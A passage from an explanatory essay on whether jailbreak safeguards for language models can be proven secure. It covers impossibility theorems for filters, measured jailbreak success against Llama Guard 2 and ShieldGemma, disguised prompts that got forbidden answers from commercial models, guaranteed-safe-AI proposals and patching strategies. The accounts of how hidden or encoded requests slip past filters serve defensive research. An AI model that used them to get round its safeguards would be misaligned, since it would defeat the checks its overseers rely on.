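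Here, "much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, for some *ε* below one that the theorem doesn't specify. If *ε* were one half, then for a puzzle of a million steps the theorem would cover only filters limited to well under a thousand steps. The theorem therefore doesn't formally cover a filter that takes a tenth as long as the model. But if the puzzle really has no shortcut, that filter couldn't solve it either.

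### From an altered model to a real one

The theorem shows that some models can't be protected by a fast filter, but not that any existing model is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their altered model is contrived, since it searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys what it finds. But they argue that an outside regulator who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model. They also note that people considered a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

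Ball, Gluch and colleagues then looked for the same gap in existing systems. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the published version of the paper, they tested 1,097 jailbreak prompts on two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts, and 66% to 88% when the researchers disguised them in ways that take some work to decode. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts, and 92% with the most effective disguise. In a follow-up, Fairoze and others used the same idea to get forbidden answers from commercial models, including Google's Gemini. Fairoze says in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that they "didn't really use any actual cryptography".

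These tests confirm that a model can sometimes read what a small filter can't, but they don't reproduce the conditions of the theorem. The theorem's prompts look innocent and work only on the altered model, whereas the disguised prompts in the tests work on real models but look unusual. A filter could therefore block them by rejecting any text it can't read, though it would also block some harmless puzzles and code.

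Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that the harm in an answer shows only after a very long computation, or after someone acts on the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They agree that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a weapon are closer to that case, because an attacker has to be able to understand and use them.

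### Giving the filter more

A developer could avoid the theorem about prompts by giving the filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that companies should spend at least as much on safety as on capability. But they warn that a filter as powerful as the model might itself be unsafe. They make this objection to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to use a "Scientist AI", which explains the world without pursuing goals, to guard less trustworthy systems. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guard is equally capable and can be trusted. One answer is that the guard may be trustworthy because it does less. If it only estimates whether an action is dangerous, it can't replace a system that writes software and sends emails.

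Running a second large model on every message would also be expensive. A two-stage filter like Anthropic's costs less but doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the cheap first stage doesn't flag the theorem's adversarial prompts and so never sends them to the stronger second stage.

The theorem covers only filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't apply to defences that read the model's activations. Once a model has decoded a hidden request, its activations should contain some trace of the request, which probes like those of Anthropic and OpenAI may detect. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also proposes detecting harm from a model's internal states, and argues that external filters miss this information. No theorem guarantees that these defences work, and Glukhov and colleagues had already warned that such guarantees could be hard to establish.

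### Defences that rewrite the prompt

A defence may also change a suspicious prompt and pass it on, as paraphrasing and SmoothLLM do. Ball and colleagues connect such defences to watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a text as a particular model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden request can too, so a fast filter limited to those edits can't remove every such request.

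*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a related result without cryptography. It gives every prompt a danger score and calls a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold *τ*. The defence must leave safe prompts unchanged and be continuous, meaning it makes similar changes to similar prompts. The paper proves that any such defence also leaves some prompt with a score of exactly *τ* unchanged.

Suppose the prompts lie along a line, with danger increasing to the right. The defence leaves every prompt to the left of the threshold *τ* unchanged. The prompt at *τ* has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so a continuous defence can't change it either. Just to the right of *τ*, the defence can make only small changes. If danger rises steeply enough there, some prompts remain above the threshold even after the defence changes them.

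Real prompts consist of separate tokens and don't form a continuous line, so a defence can treat two neighbouring prompts very differently, most simply by refusing one and answering the other. *The Defense Trilemma* includes a version of its result for finite sets of prompts, in which a defence that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn different prompts into the same one. A system that replaces every harmful request with the same refusal meets that condition without losing anything the developer wanted to keep. The remaining difficulty is deciding which requests are harmful.

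## The arguments for and against requiring proof

The impossibility theorems don't rule out useful proofs, so developers and governments still have to decide when to require one. Some researchers want developers to prove that a powerful system is safe before releasing it. Others would rather make attacks difficult, watch for the ones that succeed and fix weaknesses quickly.

### Testing against an unknown attacker

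Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, whose team reported adversarial examples in 2013. They point out that users got past ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They add that testers can report only what they find, and "there is always a risk that an adversary could be more competent".

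Running more random tests helps less than it seems, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Conditions can also change after testing. A self-driving car may pass a million miles of trials, and then other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, once their systems are dangerous enough. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The physicist Max Tegmark, another member of the group, goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He would ban artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as the law bans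 selling drugs without such bounds.

The comparison with drug regulation supports measuring risk more than it supports requiring proof, because regulators get their figures for drugs from clinical trials, which are tests. A better argument for proof is that future jailbreaks may not resemble past ones, since attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Drug trials avoid this problem because future patients resemble the patients in the trial.

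Testing can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a proof. Anthropic's first bounty exposed a software error that showed users extra text after the classifier had flagged a reply. Anyone writing a proof about the classifier would probably have assumed that the software stopped the reply at once.

### When one failure may be enough

Repeated patching relies on learning from failures, so it works best when each failure does little damage. If a safeguard stops 99.99% of 100,000 serious attempts, ten still succeed. Ten rude replies hardly matter, but ten people with working instructions for a biological weapon could cause a disaster that no later patch would undo.

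However, a successful jailbreak is still several steps away from a disaster. The attacker may also need many correct answers, materials and practical skill, and may fail at any step. They may also get the same help elsewhere. A proof about one company's model protects few people if anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. Such a proof matters most while the best-protected models can do dangerous things that other models can't.

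### Cheap search helps both sides

Nora Ammann's 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how AI models reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including one that had survived in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A short script prompted a model to read each file, look for a weakness and check that it was real. Ammann, of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, calls finding and patching such bugs "a cat-and-mouse game". Better search helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install every repair.

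Patching a jailbreak differs from patching a software bug in two ways. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, so no machines are left unpatched. But retraining a classifier usually only makes a particular kind of attack less likely to work, while a software patch can remove a bug completely.

AI also reduces the work of writing proofs. Proving seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 programming tasks, ordinary AI models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A program can check a finished proof quickly, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

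All of those tasks came with a precise statement of what the code should do. In another of Ammann's examples, AI helped to prove that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. There is no comparably precise definition of a harmless answer, and Ammann warns that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against".

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for any system that combines three components.

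- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

With *S* for the specification and *W* for a set of possible world models, the guarantee has the form

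Pr[the outcome violates *S*] ≤ *δ*, according to every model in *W*.

The mathematics tutor example shows why a world model is necessary. A developer can check the rule "no reply contains a digit" by looking at the reply alone, but proving the rule "no pupil learns the answer from the tutor" requires a model of what pupils can work out from a hint.

Using a set of world models allows for uncertainty, such as uncertainty about what a person will do. The set can include every behaviour that seems possible, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for each one. A larger set makes the guarantee more reliable but harder to prove.

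Most existing safeguards fall well short of this standard. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. Anthropic's "constitution" for its classifiers would be at about level 2, because it consists of plain-language rules that another AI system interprets. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Automated red teaming that adjusts its attacks to the system's replies is at level 4.

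### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs before they take effect.

The programme has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for writing models and proofs because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reported that £18 million had moved from that work to software tools for modelling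 and proof, and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. According to its web page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

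ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. It dropped that plan partly because it no longer expected companies to keep risky AI off the open market. None of its reasons for the change was a finding that guaranteed safe AI can't work. Its new projects may make software harder to attack, and a verified system for containing agents could limit their actions much as CaMeL does, but the projects won't establish which answers a chatbot should refuse.

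### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this difficulty themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and on many other facts about the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the model believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases.

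A developer could measure something easier than harm, such as whether an answer names a restricted chemical. This substitute may work well in ordinary conversations but fail once someone exploits the difference between it and harm. The tutor's digit filter has the same flaw.

The group's main reply is that other approaches have to define harm too. Anthropic's classifiers depend on a written list, and refusal training depends on a model that grades answers. A formal specification at least lets regulators and the public see and challenge the developer's choices. AI systems could also help by finding cases where two proposed definitions disagree. Where a perfect definition isn't possible, a developer can choose a stricter rule that guarantees safety but also forbids some harmless behaviour.

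This reply is only partly convincing. An imperfect definition causes mistakes with or without a proof, but people may stop looking for them once they have a certificate. A stricter rule works well when the harmless behaviour it forbids has little value. It would work badly for a general assistant if it blocked a large share of ordinary chemistry questions.

### How much the proofs cover, and at what price

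Schwinn and colleagues describe a way to put attacks and certificates on the same scale. For a prompt *x*, a model *f* and an attack set *A*(*x*), the worst possible change in the model's response is

*D*(*x*) = max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of *d*( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*) ),

where *d* measures how much two responses differ. Finding this maximum exactly is usually impractical. An attack shows that *D* is at least a certain size, and a certificate proves that it is at most a certain size. If the best attack causes a change of 0.2 and the certificate allows up to 0.9, the true value could be anywhere in between. Schwinn and colleagues expect this gap to be especially large for language models, because the models are so big and language is so complex.

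Even a small gap would give no information about attacks outside *A*(*x*), and most semantic jailbreaks are outside the sets that researchers have certified. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this limit because its verifier can check each output before it takes effect, however the user worded the request. Domain certification also covers every prompt, and CaMeL covers every untrusted text. But these methods work only if someone can define the permitted outputs or actions, so the hard task becomes specifying harm rather than listing attacks.

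Requiring proof also adds expense and makes systems less useful. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended assistant, and SmoothLLM has to run the model on several copies of each prompt. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that a developer who offered only verified software in place of generally capable AI couldn't compete.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of the burden of requiring proof to ease over time. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new model, while a good specification and efficient proof tools could serve many models. That argument applies to work a developer does once, but not to SmoothLLM's extra copies, which take computation on every request, or to the harmless answers that a strict rule blocks every day.

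### A proof about a model of the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that "mathematical proofs work on symbol systems not on the world". His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of bugs. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounted for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

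He is even more doubtful about biology. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he is attacking a much harder task than the one Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, which includes DNA-making machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens. But their paper contains both a modest proposal and an ambitious one. The modest one, a machine that checks orders against a list of known pathogens, needs no simulated patient, although it may miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Dickson's objection is a serious problem for the ambitious one, an AI system that would verify, for any given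 sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by pointing out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also show how to allow for errors. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

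(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With *ε* = 0.1%, that is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. They therefore suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited time and verify it again before letting it continue.

Dickson also asks how a user could know that a proof applies to the chatbot they are using over the internet. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and suggests that researchers build on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A gap between design and use is a practical danger. Anthropic discovered that its classifiers did not cover its contractors' platforms, and even a perfect proof about the classifiers would not have protected the conversations there.

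### Raising the cost of an attack

The alternative to requiring proof is to combine several imperfect safeguards with monitoring, bounties and fast repairs. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend defence in depth, but it helps less if the same attacks get past every safeguard.

Suppose three safeguards each let through 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.05³ = 0.0125% of attacks get past all three. If the same attacks defeat each one, 5% get past all three, and the extra safeguards add nothing. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which 1% of attacks get past any safeguard and the three fail independently on the rest. The last column assumes the company bans an account after ten blocked attempts.

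| How the safeguards fail | Attacks that get past all three | Average attempts before one succeeds | Accounts needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0125% | 8,000 | about 800 |
| Together on 1% of attacks | about 1% | about 100 | about 10 |
| Always together | 5% | 20 | 2 or 3 |

In the middle case, the failure rate is about 80 times higher than it would be if the safeguards were independent. Nearly all the successful attacks come from the 1% that defeat every safeguard, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Developers therefore gain more from using safeguards that fail on different attacks, such as Anthropic's probe and classifier, than from just increasing the number of safeguards.

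Bans can make a small failure rate hard to exploit. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. If each query had an independent 0.0125% chance of success, an attacker who was never banned could expect about 80 successes from that many. With a ban after ten blocked attempts, the attacker would need hundreds of accounts to expect even one. But the table's figures depend on attackers choosing their attempts at random, and a skilled attacker can practise on a similar system and arrive with an attack that already works.

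Bounties encourage people to report weaknesses to the developer before anyone exploits them. They work best when the reward is worth the effort and more attractive than the alternatives, such as selling the method. Weaknesses can remain even after a long bounty programme, as Anthropic's later public demonstration suggested.

### Repair from a few examples

The aim of fast repair is to make each successful jailbreak short-lived. *Rapid Response* (2024) was an early test of whether a developer could generalise from a handful of attacks. Its best method used a language model to write many variations on each observed jailbreak, then trained an input classifier to block them. With one observed example of each jailbreak strategy, the classifier cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for less familiar variants.

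Even a 15-fold reduction may not stop a persistent attacker. If an attack originally succeeded half the time, about 3.3% of attempts would still work.

Later experience also supports only part of the case for fast repair. Developers can fix a known attack quickly, but they can't be sure the next one will take much longer to find. Anthropic almost completely blocked the technique behind Fable 5's suspension, whereas AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's repairs.

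The value of fast repair depends on how that search time compares with the time a repair takes. Suppose attackers need a time *F* to find each new jailbreak, and the developer needs a time *R* to notice and fix it. If the attackers start again after each repair, the system is open to attack for a share

*R* / (*F* + *R*)

of the time. If the search takes six hours and the repair takes a week, that is about 97% of the time. If the search takes three months, it is about 7%. Attackers who keep searching while an earlier jailbreak still works would do better than this, and a developer can't repair a jailbreak that it never notices.

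Safeguards and repairs therefore depend on each other, because a fast repair is almost useless unless the safeguard is strong enough to give the developer time to make it. Even the 7% may be too much for the most dangerous subjects.

### Making the problem measurable

Schwinn and colleagues think researchers should first break the problem into measurable parts. Current tests don't separate what a model should refuse from whether an attacker can change its behaviour. Some benchmarks, for example, treat reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it. A low score may then reflect only a difference in policy, not how well the model resists attack.

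They propose testing one kind of harm at a time, with goals that a program can check reliably. One goal might be to make a model use a slur. Another might be to extract a secret key from a model trained to reveal it only after a particular hidden input. The researchers know that such an input exists, so an attack that fails to get the key isn't strong enough. They want this research to use open models and shared leaderboards so that others can repeat it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently identified similar difficulties in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, with case studies that include jailbreaks.

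Simple tests can miss important attacks. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people, not automated programs, discovered that changing a request's grammar or making it more polite could jailbreak most leading models of the time. A defence that protects a secret key may not recognise dangerous advice. Testing a single model also leaves out the filters and monitoring that real systems have.

Schwinn and colleagues also predicted in February 2025 that few people would re-test other researchers' language-model defences because the work was expensive. Nasr and colleagues published such a re-test eight months later, but their team included researchers from three leading AI companies, so cost may still discourage smaller groups.

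Better measurement would help developers whether they seek proofs or keep patching. A proof requires an exactly defined property, and patching requires a reliable way to tell whether the last patch worked. Researchers can measure how well a model keeps a key secret without agreeing on which chemistry questions it should answer.

### Where the two sides part

The first disagreement is about how bad a single failure could be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society set a "societal risk curve", which limits how often accidents of each size may happen in a year. People who think one jailbreak could lead to a pandemic would set that limit so low that testing could never show that a system meets it, while people who think a jailbreak mostly provides information that is already available would accept far more failures. Studies of how much a jailbroken model helps a novice would do more to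 settle this than another measurement of attack success rates.

They also disagree about how much of what matters can be put into exact rules. Nearly everyone accepts that a developer can write such rules about which files an assistant may send. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope that AI can help people extend them to much broader kinds of harm. Dickson expects formal proofs to remain useful mainly for software and simplified models. Independent groups could test this by writing specifications for the same subject and checking how often these conflict on difficult requests, such as the one about igniting fireworks at a distance.

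Finally, the two sides disagree about how the cost of attacks will change. If an attack costs $1 million to develop today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $1,000 in ten years, and safeguards that now stop everyone except specialists will stop very few people. If better safeguards double the cost every year as automation halves it, the cost will stay at $1 million. The evidence so far is compatible with either outcome. AISI's experts have needed more time to jailbreak the best-protected models, but its automated attack was cheap to run once specialists had developed it.
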